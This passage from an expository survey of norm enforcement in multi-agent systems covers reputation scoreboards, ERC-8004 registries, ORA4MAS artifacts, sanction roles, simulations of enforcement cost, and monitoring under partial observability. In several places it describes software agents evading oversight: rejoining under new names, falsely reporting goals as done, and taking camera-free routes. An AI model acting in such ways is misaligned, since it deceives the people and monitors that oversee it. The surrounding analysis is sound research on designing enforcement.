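Hübner and colleagues print 2/3 for Marc's results, which would give him a score of 0.26, but the value should be 1/2 because one of the two papers he worked on failed. Alice would come first even without her extra work, with a score of 0.375, although they attribute her first place to it because pro-activeness has the largest weight. Most of that lead comes from not having worked on the failed paper. With the original weights, that failure lowers Bob's score by 0.08, although he did all his work, while neglecting the references lowers Marc's by only 0.03. Hübner and colleagues want agents to share in the success or failure of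 joint tasks so that they choose their partners carefully. But if the scoreboard is supposed to enforce norms, breaking a norm should lower an agent's score more than an unlucky choice of partner does. The weights 2, 1 and 1 come closer to this, since neglecting the references then lowers Marc's score by 0.125, while the failed paper still lowers Bob's by 0.08. But the failed paper also lowers Marc's score by 0.125, because it was one of only two he worked on.

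The formula also does not account for deadlines. An obligation counts as violated until the agent fulfils it, so a buyer with three days left to pay would already have a lower score. Hübner and colleagues had not yet tried the scoreboard in a real organisation.

AI agents now have a public scoreboard on the Ethereum blockchain. It follows a proposed standard, ERC-8004, which *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes as three registries: one for agents' identities, one for client feedback and one for independent checks of agents' work. The study found no live registry for independent checks on the blockchains it examined, so client feedback is the main evidence. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements by Xiong and colleagues showing that this feedback rarely includes any declared evidence that the client and the agent had dealt with each other. The scoreboard of Hübner and colleagues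 avoids this weakness because the organisation's software observes the work directly, but strangers on a blockchain have no common organisation to keep such records.

### Starting again under a new name

An agent that can rejoin under another name can escape a bad reputation, just as it can escape a suspension by a law controller. *Incentive compatible mechanisms for norm monitoring in open multi-agent systems* (2018) notes that rejoining this way may also make fines impossible to levy. If an excluded agent could rejoin the file-sharing network as a newcomer, its reputation would start at 0.8 again, and it could drop another 15 queries before it risked exclusion.

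A lower starting value would make this less attractive. If newcomers started at 0.55, a cheat would be excluded after dropping three queries. But honest newcomers would also start at 0.55, because any of them might be an old violator. Each would have to pass on 25 queries to reach 0.8, and three early network faults would exclude it for good.

Registering identities on a blockchain doesn't solve the problem. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) distinguishes a protocol identity, a lasting entry in a registry, from an economic identity, and finds that ERC-8004 provides only the first. One firm could hold many entries. Each entry is also a transferable token with feedback attached, so a firm could buy one that already has a good reputation.

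Even an agent that keeps its name will obey only if future dealings are worth enough to it. In the earlier sale example, a buyer gains 10 by not paying and 6 from each honest purchase. If sellers excluded a buyer after its first unpaid debt, the threat would deter any buyer that expected to make at least two more purchases.

*AgentValve* warns that an agent that bases its payments directly on a public score has no limit on what it can lose. A buyer could pay promptly for fifty lots at 10 and then default on one at 5,000, gaining more than it would from 800 further honest purchases. For a sale that large, the seller would do better to ask for a deposit, if both sides trust someone to hold it.

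## Should the infrastructure or an agent judge a violation?

When a buyer misses a payment deadline, one design has a law controller suspend the buyer immediately, while another has a controller agent request a fixed drop in the buyer's reputation. In both, the software that detects the violation also decides the response. Kitio, Boissier and colleagues (2008) object in *Organisational Artifacts and Agents for Open Multi-Agent Organisations* that this gives the infrastructure too much power. They want the infrastructure to keep detecting violations but let agents decide what to do about each one.

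Kitio and colleagues criticise all middleware that sits between an organisation's members and the network and applies the organisation's rules, including AMELI's governors. If a member attempts something forbidden, the middleware detects the attempt, prevents it and chooses the sanction without input from any agent. They also object on practical grounds that a designer who wants to treat late payers more gently has to rewrite a service inside the middleware, although agents are meant to make such decisions.

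### One manager for the whole organisation

*S-Moise+* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2005) describes middleware of the type that Kitio and colleagues criticise. The middleware runs organisations written in Moise+, a language with three parts. The structural part lists the roles, the groups and how many agents may play each role. The functional part breaks a shared goal into a tree of smaller goals, called a scheme, and bundles these goals into missions that agents commit to. The deontic part specifies which roles may or must commit to which missions.

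Their example is a football team whose defence has exactly one goalkeeper and three backs. In one rehearsed attack, a midfielder must take on the mission of running to the opponents' back line.

Every agent has an OrgBox, an interface much like a governor. The whole organisation has one OrgManager, which records the groups, roles, missions and goals. An agent that wants to become goalkeeper asks through its OrgBox. The OrgManager makes the change only if it breaks no constraint, so it rejects a second goalkeeper. It also tells agents when they can start on a goal. For example, it tells the midfielder to move into position once a back has won the ball.

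The criticism fits S-Moise+ only in part. The OrgManager does decide every request alone, and Boissier and Hübner add that putting all the management in one agent makes the system hard to scale. But the 2005 version could only block actions, not punish agents. Hübner, Sichman and Boissier left detecting unmet obligations and imposing sanctions to future work, so a midfielder that never took on its mission would have faced no consequence. AMELI's 2004 version could also block actions, but it attached no penalties to its obligations.

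### Passive tools and agents that decide

Kitio and colleagues propose ORA4MAS (Organisational Artifacts for Multi-Agent Systems), which replaces the central manager with organisational artifacts and organisational agents.

An artifact is a passive tool. Kitio and colleagues compare it to a coffee machine, which has buttons and a display but does nothing on its own initiative. An organisational agent, like a human manager, sets up the artifacts, watches their displays and decides what to do about violations. A member agent can also do this job.

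Boissier and Hübner describe five artifacts:

| Artifact | What it displays | What it blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OrgBoard | The organisation's specification and a list of the other artifacts | Groups that break the specification |
| GroupBoard | Who plays which role in one group | Role adoptions that exceed a limit or combine incompatible roles |
| SchemeBoard | Who has committed to which mission, and the state of each goal | Commitments that exceed a limit or come from outside the responsible group |
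| NormativeBoard | The state of each obligation | Nothing |
| ReputationBoard | Scores for each agent (the public scoreboard described earlier) | Nothing |

Each group has its own GroupBoard and each running scheme its own SchemeBoard, which spreads the OrgManager's work over many components.

In this account, artifacts block actions and detect unmet norms, while agents evaluate, judge and sanction. In *Organisation Oriented Programming with Moise+ at the system and agent levels* (Hübner, 2009), from the same project, artifacts also evaluate compliance, so agents decide only about sanctions.

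A buyer might pay by bank transfer, which the market's records don't show. An agent that evaluates the case can conclude that the buyer broke no norm. If an artifact has already found a violation from those records, the agent can waive the fine, but the violation stays on the buyer's record.

### A role limit

In the main example from Kitio and colleagues, agents called Tom, Eva, Joe and Bob write a paper together. Their group needs exactly one editor and between one and five writers. Tom, who is also the organisational agent, creates the GroupBoard and adopts the role of editor. Suppose Eva then asks to be editor as well. The GroupBoard applies this norm, which Boissier and Hübner state for any role and any limit:

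```
IF    number of agents playing the role >= maximum for the role
THEN  FORBIDDEN( any agent DO adoptRole(role) )
```

The group has one editor and the maximum is one, so the GroupBoard denies the request. Eva has not violated anything, so Tom has nothing to judge. The GroupBoard would also stop Tom from becoming a writer, because Moise+ treats two roles as incompatible unless the specification declares them compatible.

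Even a limit this simple can cause trouble. If Tom's program hung, the GroupBoard would still list him as editor and keep refusing Eva. ORA4MAS lets agents remedy this by adapting or replacing artifacts while the organisation is running. But the only organisational agent in this group is the one that has stalled, so the group would need a second one.

### An obligation to achieve a goal

Bob, as a writer, has committed to the mission of compiling the references. The norm that binds him reads, in simplified form:

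```
IF    Bob has committed to a mission
      and the goal "compile references" belongs to that mission
      and the goal is possible
THEN  OBLIGED( Bob DO compile references BEFORE deadline )
```

A goal becomes possible when the agents have achieved all the goals it depends on and every mission has enough agents. The NormativeBoard tracks the obligation through these states:

1. **Inactive.** The writers have not finished the sections, so Bob cannot start on the references.
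2. **Active.** The last section is finished. The SchemeBoard marks Bob's goal as possible, and the condition of the norm now holds.
3. **Fulfilled.** Bob compiles the references before the deadline and marks the goal as achieved.
4. **Unfulfilled.** The deadline passes first, and the NormativeBoard displays this.

If the obligation is unfulfilled, the artifacts do nothing more, so Tom has to notice the display and decide how to respond. He might give Bob another day because Joe delivered a section late, ask Eva to compile the references instead, or stop working with Bob. As editor, Tom has a reason to act because he wants the paper finished, but he won't necessarily judge the violation impartially.

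The small market's payment norm would work the same way. The buyer's goal of paying becomes possible when a seller accepts its offer, and an unpaid debt appears on the NormativeBoard and stays there until an organisational agent deals with it.

Detection in this design is weaker than it looks because agents report their own achievement of goals. Bob could mark the references as done without compiling any, and the NormativeBoard would show his obligation as fulfilled. Kitio and colleagues avoid this problem in their example by assuming obedient agents. The problem would arise in a market unless the designer connected the artifacts to the payment records, so that the system didn't rely on a buyer's own report that it had paid.

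The documentation of MOISE, the platform that developed from this work, has a version of the example in which an agent called Carol commits to writing sections but ignores any obligation to compile the references. The artifacts signal when an obligation arises and whether an agent has met it, and each agent reacts according to its own plans.

The broader aim, according to *Instrumenting multi-agent organisations with organisational artifacts and agents* (Hübner, Boissier and colleagues, 2010), is to help ordinary agents take part in monitoring, adapting and defining their organisation. Kitio and colleagues call this giving power back to the agents. In the paper-writing example, though, most of the power goes to Tom. He replaces a program that applied the same rule to everyone, and he may or may not accept his colleague Bob's excuse.

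Boissier and Hübner also overstate the contrast when they write that earlier infrastructures, including AMELI, eliminate agents' autonomy. A buyer whose message AMELI rejects can still decide what to do next, as Eva can when the GroupBoard rejects her request. The two designs differ mainly in how they handle obligations.

### Dividing up the decision

Tom's decision combines several jobs that different agents could do. Nardin and colleagues separate them in a model of the sanctioning process. It builds on four stages proposed by Balke and Villatoro, which are detecting the violation, determining the sanction, applying it, and monitoring whether it worked. Nardin and colleagues assign the work to five capabilities:

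| Capability | Its work | When a buyer has not paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detector | Notices when an agent complies with or violates a norm | Finds no payment at the deadline |
| Evaluator | Decides whether to apply a sanction, and which one | Considers the buyer's history and excuse |
| Executor | Applies the sanction | Collects a fine or warns other sellers |
| Controller | Records sanctions and watches their effects | Checks whether the buyer pays on time afterwards |
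| Legislator | Revises the norms and sanctions | Extends a deadline that many honest buyers miss |

The Controller in this table is unrelated to law controllers and to the controller agents that act on reputations. One agent can have all five capabilities, or an organisation can divide them among several agents. For example, a neighbour who stops dealing with an unreliable partner is both Evaluator and Executor, whereas a judge needs the police to carry out a prison sentence.

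The capabilities share two stores of information. De Jure contains the official norms and sanctions, and De Facto records how agents responded to earlier violations. The two may differ. For example, if De Jure lists a fine for late payment but De Facto shows that nobody has collected one for a year, the Legislator can drop the fine or find out why Evaluators avoid it.

De Facto also helps an Evaluator that has no experience of its own. In the solar-panel example, Joseph based his warning about Mary on how others usually respond to such a failure. The Controller then lets him learn from the result. If the warning keeps Mary from finding new partners, he values that sanction more highly for this kind of fault, and less highly if it doesn't. This measures whether the sanction hurt Mary, not whether she now services her panel.

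Nardin and colleagues developed the model because they found existing systems too rigid. In MaNEA, for example, enforcing agents monitor members but must apply the specific penalty or reward attached to each norm. Although these enforcers are called agents, they have no more discretion than a rule in middleware. Nardin and colleagues want an Evaluator to be able to choose among several kinds of sanction or waive the sanction.

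Having several sanctions to choose from is useful because they serve different purposes. Nardin and colleagues distinguish punishing an agent, rewarding it, temporarily preventing it from acting, showing it how to comply, and giving it the means to comply. If Mary's panel failed because she didn't know how to service it, advice may do more good than a fine. Their energy example also shows that discretion can be limited. The regulator may fine an energy provider between 1% and 5% of its monthly profit, so the regulator can consider the circumstances and the provider still knows the most it can be fined.

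### Agents that carry their own rules

Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, put these capabilities into ordinary agents. Each agent can have its own copy of the norms and an engine that works out which obligations and sanctions apply. The norms are written in NPL(s), which extends an earlier language, NPL, with separate rules for sanctions. Adapted to the small market, with some punctuation left out, a program could look like this:

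```
norm n1:  accepted(Offer, Buyer, Price)
          -> obligation(Buyer, not cancelled(Offer),
                        paid(Offer), '24 hours')
          if unfulfilled: late(Buyer, Price)

norm n2:  sanction(Buyer, fine(X))
          -> obligation(defender, true,
                        apply_fine(Buyer, X), '1 hour')
          if unfulfilled: idle

sanction-rule late(Buyer, Price): not emergency(Buyer)
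          -> sanction(Buyer, fine(Price))

sanction-rule idle
          -> sanction(defender, remove_from_system)
```

An obligation names the agent, a condition that must continue to hold, the goal and the deadline. If the seller cancels the sale, the condition in n1 fails and the obligation becomes inactive. (In NPL(s) this state is final, whereas in the NormativeBoard "inactive" means that an obligation has not started.) If 24 hours pass without payment, the engine applies the rule "late", which creates a fine unless the agent's records contain an emergency for that buyer. The fine activates n2, which gives a defender one hour to collect it.

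Norm n2 is a procedural norm in Boella and van der Torre's sense, because it makes enforcement a duty. In the example from Yan and colleagues, Alice misses a three-second deadline and Bob has two seconds to apply the fine. If Bob fails, another rule requires his removal from the system.

The engine can only infer that a sanction is due. Yan and colleagues note that an agent or the environment then has to read this conclusion and act on it, as when a traffic system fines a driver who runs a red light. They assume that the environment removes Bob. Their agents can judge one another, but the last sanction in the chain depends on infrastructure that carries it out automatically.

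Yan and colleagues apply the design to myJoghurt, a laboratory plant that fills bottles with liquids such as milk and yoghurt. A plant agent assigns orders to unit agents, which each run a filling station. A valve agent estimates how fast the liquid will flow and controls how long the valve stays open. Its estimates can be wrong because liquids differ and residue may clog the valve. The norm requires each bottle to contain the right liquid in an amount within a set tolerance.

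| Who sanctions whom | Sanction | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit agent, valve agent | Adjust the estimated flow rate | The valve agent's image falls below a threshold |
| Unit agent, valve agent | Start the self-cleaning procedure | Three violations in a row |
| Plant agent, unit agent | Lower the unit agent's image | The image is already below a threshold |
| Plant agent, unit agent | Stop giving it orders | Five violations in a row |
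| Plant agent, unit agent | Ask a person to repair the station | Five violations in a row |

An agent's "image" here is another agent's opinion of it, based on direct experience. The sanctions suit the likely causes, which a fine would not fix. A few bad bottles suggest a poor estimate, a longer run suggests a clogged valve, and a run that continues after cleaning suggests a fault that a person needs to fix.

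But the case is a limited test of the idea. Most of its sanctions are repairs, and none is applied to an agent that wants to underfill bottles. Yan and colleagues assume that Executors obey. They also leave out the Controller and the Legislator, although they list the past effectiveness of sanctions among the factors an agent should consider. Without a Controller, it is unclear how an agent would learn that cleaning the valve had helped.

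The factory agents also have little discretion. They sanction one another when a count or a score crosses a threshold, which an artifact could do just as well. An artifact could also apply the market program's exception for emergencies, since a buyer with any other good excuse still owes the fine. Moving the judgement into an agent makes it easier to give each agent different rules, but judging an excuse that nobody foresaw requires an agent that can depart from its rules.

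### When a judge does better than a rule

An automatic fine wrongs only buyers with a good excuse, whereas an agent that hears excuses can make mistakes in both directions. Suppose that 100 buyers miss the deadline and ten of them have a good excuse. In this invented example, one judge gets one case in 20 wrong and another gets one case in five wrong, whether the excuse is good or bad:

| Who decides | Good excuse, fined anyway | No good excuse, let off | Total mistakes |
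| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic fine | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Judge wrong in 1 case in 20 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Judge wrong in 1 case in 5 | 2 | 18 | 20 |

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the judge is better than the infrastructure only when its error rate is lower than the share of buyers with a good excuse. For a ban on bids of zero units, that share is practically zero, so even an excellent judge would not be worth using. The share could be substantial for payments that may arrive by bank transfer.

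Wrongful fines may matter more than wrongful leniency, though. In the earlier example, buyers paid as long as the chance of a fine was above one third. The worse judge still fines 80% of the buyers without a good excuse, well above that threshold, and it wrongly fines only two buyers instead of ten. This depends on the judge's mistakes being unpredictable, because once buyers discover an excuse that it always accepts, the fine no longer deters anyone willing to use that excuse.

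Discretion also allows an agent to weigh considerations unrelated to the violation. Nardin and colleagues review experiments by Petersen and colleagues on how people sanction offenders. The seriousness of the offence determined how severe a sanction people chose, but whether they sanctioned at all also depended on the offender's value to them. An organisational agent that works for a market might likewise excuse a large buyer and fine a small one for the same delay.

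A judge can also be too harsh. In another of Nardin and colleagues' examples, John has to withdraw from the solar-panel group because his mother has had a heart attack, but he finds a friend to take his place and the group meets its target. The others may still decide never to work with John again, even though they accept that his withdrawal was justified.

Several judges can reach different decisions about similar cases, as John and Joseph did about Mary. ORA4MAS makes such differences more likely because it allows different organisational agents to watch different schemes. A shared De Facto store would help judges follow one another's decisions, but Nardin and colleagues do not require one, and an agent may rely partly on its own experience.

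A judge takes time and may never decide. The NormativeBoard can display an unpaid debt indefinitely if no organisational agent checks it. One way to prevent such delays is the deadline on Bob's duty to apply the fine. The market could also fine a late buyer automatically after two days unless a judge had accepted its excuse by then. If the judge did nothing, the buyer would face a predictable fine and the seller would know how long to wait.

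Automatic systems can respond to some context without a judge. Nardin and colleagues describe a mechanism by Cardoso and Oliveira that raises fines when violations exceed a threshold and lowers them when violations become rarer. The mechanism adapts to the market as a whole, but it treats a buyer whose bank was closed the same as one that never meant to pay.

### Evidence beyond worked cases

Most of the evidence for agents as judges comes from examples that researchers worked through on paper. When Kitio and colleagues published their proposal, they had not finished the first prototype and had tried the design with only one organisation language, Moise+. By 2009, Boissier and Hübner could describe the artifacts in detail and had connected the underlying platform to three agent programming languages. They did not yet have a general design for organisational agents, which are supposed to do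 the judging.

Hübner, Sichman and Boissier report that a football team of agents using S-Moise+ changed its organisation while running. This shows that a central manager can cope with changing rules, but the example did not test how to respond to violations.

Nardin and colleagues left a formal version of their process and experiments with people for future work. Yan and colleagues published working code for the factory case but had not yet tried it in the real plant or measured how well the agents performed.

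Andrighetto and Villatoro's simulations, which Nardin and colleagues summarise, compared a penalty alone with a penalty that also tells the violator which norm it broke. The second produced more compliance. This supports giving an enforcer more than one way to respond, although an automatic system could send the same explanation with every fine.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that methods for adjusting the strength of a penalty failed to stop violations when enforcers could observe only part of the system, because the enforcers had too little information. They added reputation to make up for this. An agent that judges late payers would face the same difficulty, since it can fit the sanction to the case only if it can find out what happened.

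## What does watching cost, and what does it miss?

Watching requires extra agents, messages, computation and waiting time, and a watcher still misses violations that happen where it isn't looking. Beyond some point, adding watchers uses more resources than it saves.

### Where the costs arise

| Cost | How it arises in the small market |
| --- | --- |
| Extra agents | Every member needs a governor, or the market has to reward a few defenders |
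| Extra messages | Bids pass through filters, and members warn one another about late buyers |
| Delay | A bid waits for a check, or an unpaid seller waits for someone to notice |
| Computation | Software compares messages with rules and keeps track of deadlines |
| Sanctioning | Someone has to collect the fine, or sellers lose the custom of an excluded buyer |

The largest overhead differs between the designs described so far. AMELI needs a governor for every member as well as its managers, while law controllers mainly add trips across the network. Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi, in *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement*, model a system of selfish agents in which stricter enforcement costs more. Simulations can help the designer of such a system work out how much enforcement is enough.

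### Police agents in a phone network

In *Evaluating the Cost of Enforcement by Agent-based Simulation*, Balke, De Vos and Padget (2013) studied a proposed service called a wireless mobile grid. Nearby phones that want the same file each download part of it over the mobile network, then exchange parts over a short-range wireless link. Sending data over this link takes about 4% of the energy needed over the mobile network. But a phone saves even more battery by receiving parts without sending its own, and if enough phones do this, the service collapses.

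Enforcement agents move among the ordinary phones but have no files of their own to fetch. When another phone invites an enforcement agent to join a group, the agent accepts, sends its share, and reports any phone that doesn't send its own. The network operator punishes each violation once, however many enforcement agents report it.

The simulation had 400 ordinary agents that moved at random, and each had to obtain 50 files. Balke and colleagues varied the number of enforcement agents from none to 5% of the number of ordinary agents, and the fine from one to ten times what a phone gained by not sharing. They ran each combination 50 times.

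Without enforcement, all the phones together used 0.78 of the energy they would have used if everyone had downloaded everything alone. With enforcement agents, this share was roughly between 0.55 and 0.7, counting the enforcement agents' own phones. The share fell as the number of enforcement agents rose from 1% to 3% of the number of ordinary agents, but rose again at 4% and 5%.

Balke and colleagues give two reasons for the rise. With more enforcement agents, several may see the same violation, and the extra reports achieve nothing. Successful enforcement also leaves fewer violations to find, while each agent uses as much energy as before. The first reason can't explain much of the rise, because they also found that two enforcement agents very rarely observed the same exchange.

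Higher fines also saved energy, though each increase helped less than the one before. However, the simulation understates the energy that fines would use, because the punishment is to send the violator messages that drain its battery, and the energy totals leave this out.

Enforcement agents also need a reward. Balke and colleagues assume that each one gets free phone service, worth about €15 a month. If 3% of a provider's 35.4 million customers were enforcement agents, the provider would lose €15.9 million a month, or about 45 cents per customer. They consider this rather expensive and suggest using fewer enforcement agents or paying them less. The best number of agents depends on whether the designer is trying to save energy or money.

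False accusations were rare, at 7 in 100,000. They occurred when an honest phone moved out of range before it could send its part.

### When warnings cost more than they save

The same researchers compared police agents with two alternatives in *An Agent-based Simulation Approach to Comparative Analysis of Enforcement Mechanisms* (Balke, De Vos and Padget, 2013). In one, each agent remembered who had cheated it and refused to work with that agent again. In the other, agents also asked their neighbours about potential partners. They ran 23,400 simulations with 200 to 800 agents, in various mixtures of honest agents, agents that always cheated and agents that cheated when it benefited them.

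Police agents and private memories both reduced energy use. Shared reputations raised it above the level with no enforcement, because asking and answering questions about reputation used more energy than the extra cooperation saved. The waste was greatest among honest agents, which would have cooperated anyway. Malicious agents made matters worse by spreading bad reports about other agents, which their neighbours tended to believe until they learned whom to trust.

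This is a hard case for reputation, because two phones that meet in a crowd may never meet again. In a file-sharing network with stable neighbours, as in the controller agents' experiment, a warning about a neighbour would stay useful longer.

Having fewer police agents was again better. Energy use was lower when they made up 1%, 2% or 3% of the population than when they made up 5%, and the largest force did not reduce cheating significantly further. But 3% isn't a general rule, because these agents drained the batteries the system was trying to save, whereas a governor running on a server would not. Balke and colleagues warn against applying the figures to other domains.

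### Which norms can be checked

Adding watchers doesn't help if they can't tell whether a member has broken the norm. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues sort norms by whether a machine can check them at all, and whether it can do so quickly and cheaply at any moment. The examples in this table adapt their categories to the small market:

| Can the market check the norm? | Recommended method | Example |
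| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes, cheaply and at any time | Check whenever needed | No bids for zero units |
| Yes, with additional records or signals | Add them | Every buyer must bid at least once before leaving |
| Yes, but not all the time | Check when the system is idle, on a schedule or at random | No two sellers may copy each other's product descriptions |
| Only with outside information | Pass the check to people who have it | Sellers must correct false descriptions |
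| Not directly | Look for observable signs | No secret price agreements |

In the second example, searching every auction's records whenever a buyer leaves would be slow. If the market instead stores a yes or no for each buyer and updates it at the buyer's first bid, the check is immediate.

Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues also propose an "action alarm". An enforcer registers an action to monitor, and the platform alerts the enforcer when an agent starts, performs or completes it. The enforcer then checks whether the action is allowed. In their organ transplantation example, nobody may assign an organ to a patient before testing compatibility. The alarm goes off when an assignment starts. If nobody has done the test, the enforcer halts the assignment, informs the board and records the incident. It lets the assignment continue once someone has done the test.

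Scheduled checks save computation but add delay. If the market compares product descriptions every night, a copied one can stay up for almost a day. Random checks may catch it sooner or miss it.

Exceptions to norms can also slow down checking. Dutch rules on police registers require the system to record automated retrievals of data, but a later clause exempts some retrievals that already have their own report. When there are many rules, working out at run time which one prevails takes a long time. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues therefore recommend building the exceptions into the main rule in advance. If the law changes often, a program can generate the combined rule from a version that keeps each clause separate.

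### Working out what the cameras missed

A monitor can sometimes infer an action it didn't see. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) gives an example with three robots in a building of six offices, *a* to *f*. No robot may enter an office that another robot occupies. The monitor knows where the robots start and which corridors exist, but only some corridors have cameras.

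| Robot | First move | Camera? | Second move | Camera? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | *a* to *b* | Yes | *b* to *c* | Yes |
| 2 | *d* to *a* | No | *a* to *e* | No |
| 3 | *e* to *a* | No | *a* to *b* | Yes |

During the first round of moves, the cameras record only robot 1, which does nothing wrong. The monitor can still find two violations in that round:

1. A camera sees robot 3 leave office *a* in the second round, so robot 3 must have been there after the first. It started in *e*, so its first move was from *e* to *a*. Robot 1 occupied *a* at the time, so the move was forbidden.
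2. Robot 2 started in *d*, where the corridors lead only to *a* and *e*. Other robots occupied both offices, so robot 2 broke the norm whichever way it went.

Criado and Such call a violation "identified" when the monitor can determine which action broke the norm, and "discovered" when it can determine only that some action did. In their worked example, the monitor records the wrong move for robot 2. The error doesn't matter if the response is to watch robot 2 more closely, but it would if fines differed between offices. They suggest that a system that presumes innocence should assume the least serious violation.

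#### What the inference costs

Criado and Such offer two methods for inferring unseen actions. In full reconstruction, the monitor lists every combination of unseen actions that fits the observations, and accepts an action as certain if it appears in every combination. In the approximate method, the monitor lists each unseen agent's possible actions separately. If an agent has only one possible action, the monitor accepts it and uses it to narrow down the other agents' possible actions.

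With *A* agents, *D* types of action and at most *I* ways of carrying out each type, the worst-case costs grow in proportion to

*A*^(*D* × *I*) for full reconstruction, and *A*² × *D* × *I* for the approximate method.

For ten agents and one type of action with 20 variants, the first formula gives 10²⁰ and the second 2,000. Full reconstruction is therefore practical only for small systems.

#### How many more violations it finds

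In simulations with up to 500 offices and 250 robots, Criado and Such compared the approximate method with a monitor that used only what the cameras saw:

| Corridors with cameras | Violations found from camera images alone | Identified with inference | Also discovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

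On average, the approximate method did 39% better than the ordinary monitor. Inference can also replace some cameras. With cameras in 60% of the corridors, the inferring monitor found 81% of violations, slightly more than the ordinary monitor found with cameras in 80%. In buildings small enough for full reconstruction, the approximate method and full reconstruction found almost the same violations. In a more complex test, with randomly generated actions and norms, full reconstruction did about a fifth better than the approximate method.

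Inference works best when agents have few options. In large simulations of the second kind, the approximate method found 98% of violations when there were two possible actions, compared with 53% for the ordinary monitor. With 128 possible actions, the figures were 39% and 31%. Members of an open market can do many things, so the gain there would probably be closer to that in the 128-action case.

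The simulated agents also chose their actions at random, so the results are better evidence about accidental violations than deliberate ones. A robot deliberately breaking the norm could take a corridor without a camera from an office that also had a lawful exit, and the monitor could never confirm the violation.

Obligations are harder to monitor than prohibitions. One observed action is enough to prove that an agent broke a prohibition. To prove that an agent neglected an obligation, such as making a payment, this monitor has to know what every agent did, because otherwise it could not tell whether the agent failed to pay or paid without being observed.

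### Paying members to watch

A system can have its members check one another instead of employing watchers. It could pay them out of fines, and Fagundes and colleagues studied when fines can cover the cost of monitoring while violations stay at a tolerable level. But income from fines falls as enforcement improves, and offenders in an open system may leave without paying.

In *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016) propose using tokens instead. They develop the idea further in *Incentive compatible mechanisms for norm monitoring in open multi-agent systems*. Their example is a website whose members may not post abusive comments or copyrighted images. Members earn tokens by finding bad posts before they appear. They use the tokens only for posting, and each post takes one token.

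#### Accidental violations

Suppose first that members break the norm by accident. Each post is bad with probability *b*, and the member that submits it doesn't know whether it is bad. A member that checks a post receives 1/*b* tokens if it finds the post bad and nothing otherwise, so a check earns one token on average, which is the price of a post. For example, if one post in five is bad, the reward for finding one is five tokens.

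The scheme works as follows:

1. A member that wants to post gives one token to another member, chosen at random among those below a maximum holding.
2. Members with fewer than *k* tokens volunteer to check the post, and one of them gets the job at random.
3. If the post is good, it appears on the site.
4. If the post is bad, the site discards it, and a randomly chosen member with enough tokens pays the checker 1/*b* tokens.

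Members pay one another because the number of tokens has to stay constant. If the site collected and paid out the tokens itself, a run of good or bad luck among checkers would change the total. If the total grew too large, hardly anyone would need to earn more tokens by checking, and if it fell too low, members often couldn't afford to post.

Alechina and colleagues prove that, with enough sufficiently patient members, there is a threshold *k* such that nobody can gain more than a negligible amount by deviating from it. Members who follow this threshold check every post and catch every bad one. But the scheme has another stable outcome, in which nobody volunteers and every post is published unchecked, so the site has to announce which threshold it wants members to use.

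New members start with no tokens, so before they can post, they have to check posts or happen to receive a token from someone who posts. A member therefore gains nothing by leaving and rejoining under a new name, whereas an agent punished by a controller could restore its reputation that way.

#### Deliberate violations

Enforcement can't be perfect if members break the norm on purpose. Suppose the members who check posts always catch bad ones. Then nobody submits any, and the checkers, who earn tokens only by finding bad posts, stop checking. But if nobody checks, members can gain from bad posts again. An operator that inspects its defenders only for profit has the same problem.

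The solution is to leave some posts unchecked. Let a good post be worth 1 to its author and a bad post κ (kappa) if it appears, with κ greater than 1. The site checks each post with probability 1 − 1/κ, so a bad post appears with probability 1/κ and is worth

(1/κ) × κ = 1

on average, the same as a good one. The site decides whether to order a check only after the member has submitted the post, since otherwise members would save their bad posts for unchecked rounds.

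The designer then chooses a tolerable share of bad posts, β\*, and sets the reward for finding one at 1/β\* tokens. If the actual share, β, moves away from the target, the site changes the probability of a check to

1 − β\*/(βκ).

With κ = 2 and a target of 5%, the reward is 20 tokens, and the site checks half of all posts at the target.

| Bad posts among those submitted | Probability of a check | Average value of a bad post to its author |
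| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 37.5% | 1.25 |
| 5% | 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 75% | 0.5 |

Bad posts are worth more than good ones when they make up less than 5% of all posts, and worth less when they make up more. The site encourages some violations in this way because checkers need something to find. At the 5% target, checkers catch half of the bad posts, and the other half, 2.5% of all posts, appear on the site.

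Alechina and colleagues can make this share as small as they like, but the rewards become larger and rarer. With a target of 0.1%, a checker would earn 1,000 tokens for each bad post it found, but would have to check 1,000 posts on average to find one. The calculation also assumes that the designer knows κ. If a member gained 10 from a bad post instead of 2, and the site checked half of the posts, the member would expect to gain 5 from each bad post, so it would submit only bad posts.

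#### What the simulations show

The proofs require a "sufficiently large" number of members, so Alechina and colleagues ran simulations to find out how many are enough. In the simulations, members held two tokens on average and volunteered when they had fewer than five, and one post in five was bad.

With 1,000 members, the distribution of tokens stayed very close to the predicted one over a million rounds. The distance between the two, calculated from the share of members holding each number of tokens, stayed below 0.005. With 100 members, the distance was about ten times larger, which Alechina and colleagues think may still be tolerable. When the simulation started with tokens distributed extremely unequally, their distribution came close to the predicted one after about five rounds per member.

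They also tried rewarding a checker with one token from each of several members, instead of taking the whole reward from one member. This prevented sudden large losses but left more members with no tokens.

The simulations show that tokens keep circulating in a fairly small system if members follow the rules. They don't test whether members would follow them, because the experimenters fixed the threshold for volunteering. The argument that they would relies on the proofs, which assume that members calculate their interests correctly.

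The scheme covers only norms that forbid a single action or its result, and only if someone can prove a violation quickly. It could enforce a ban on false product descriptions if checkers could show that a description was false, but it could not enforce a payment deadline.

### Guards that look a few steps ahead

A filter that blocks forbidden actions can still allow an action that will lead to a violation later. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) studies filters, called guards, that look a limited number of steps ahead. After each step, a guard sets which steps are allowed next. An ideal guard prevents every violation, blocks nothing else, and always leaves at least one step open.

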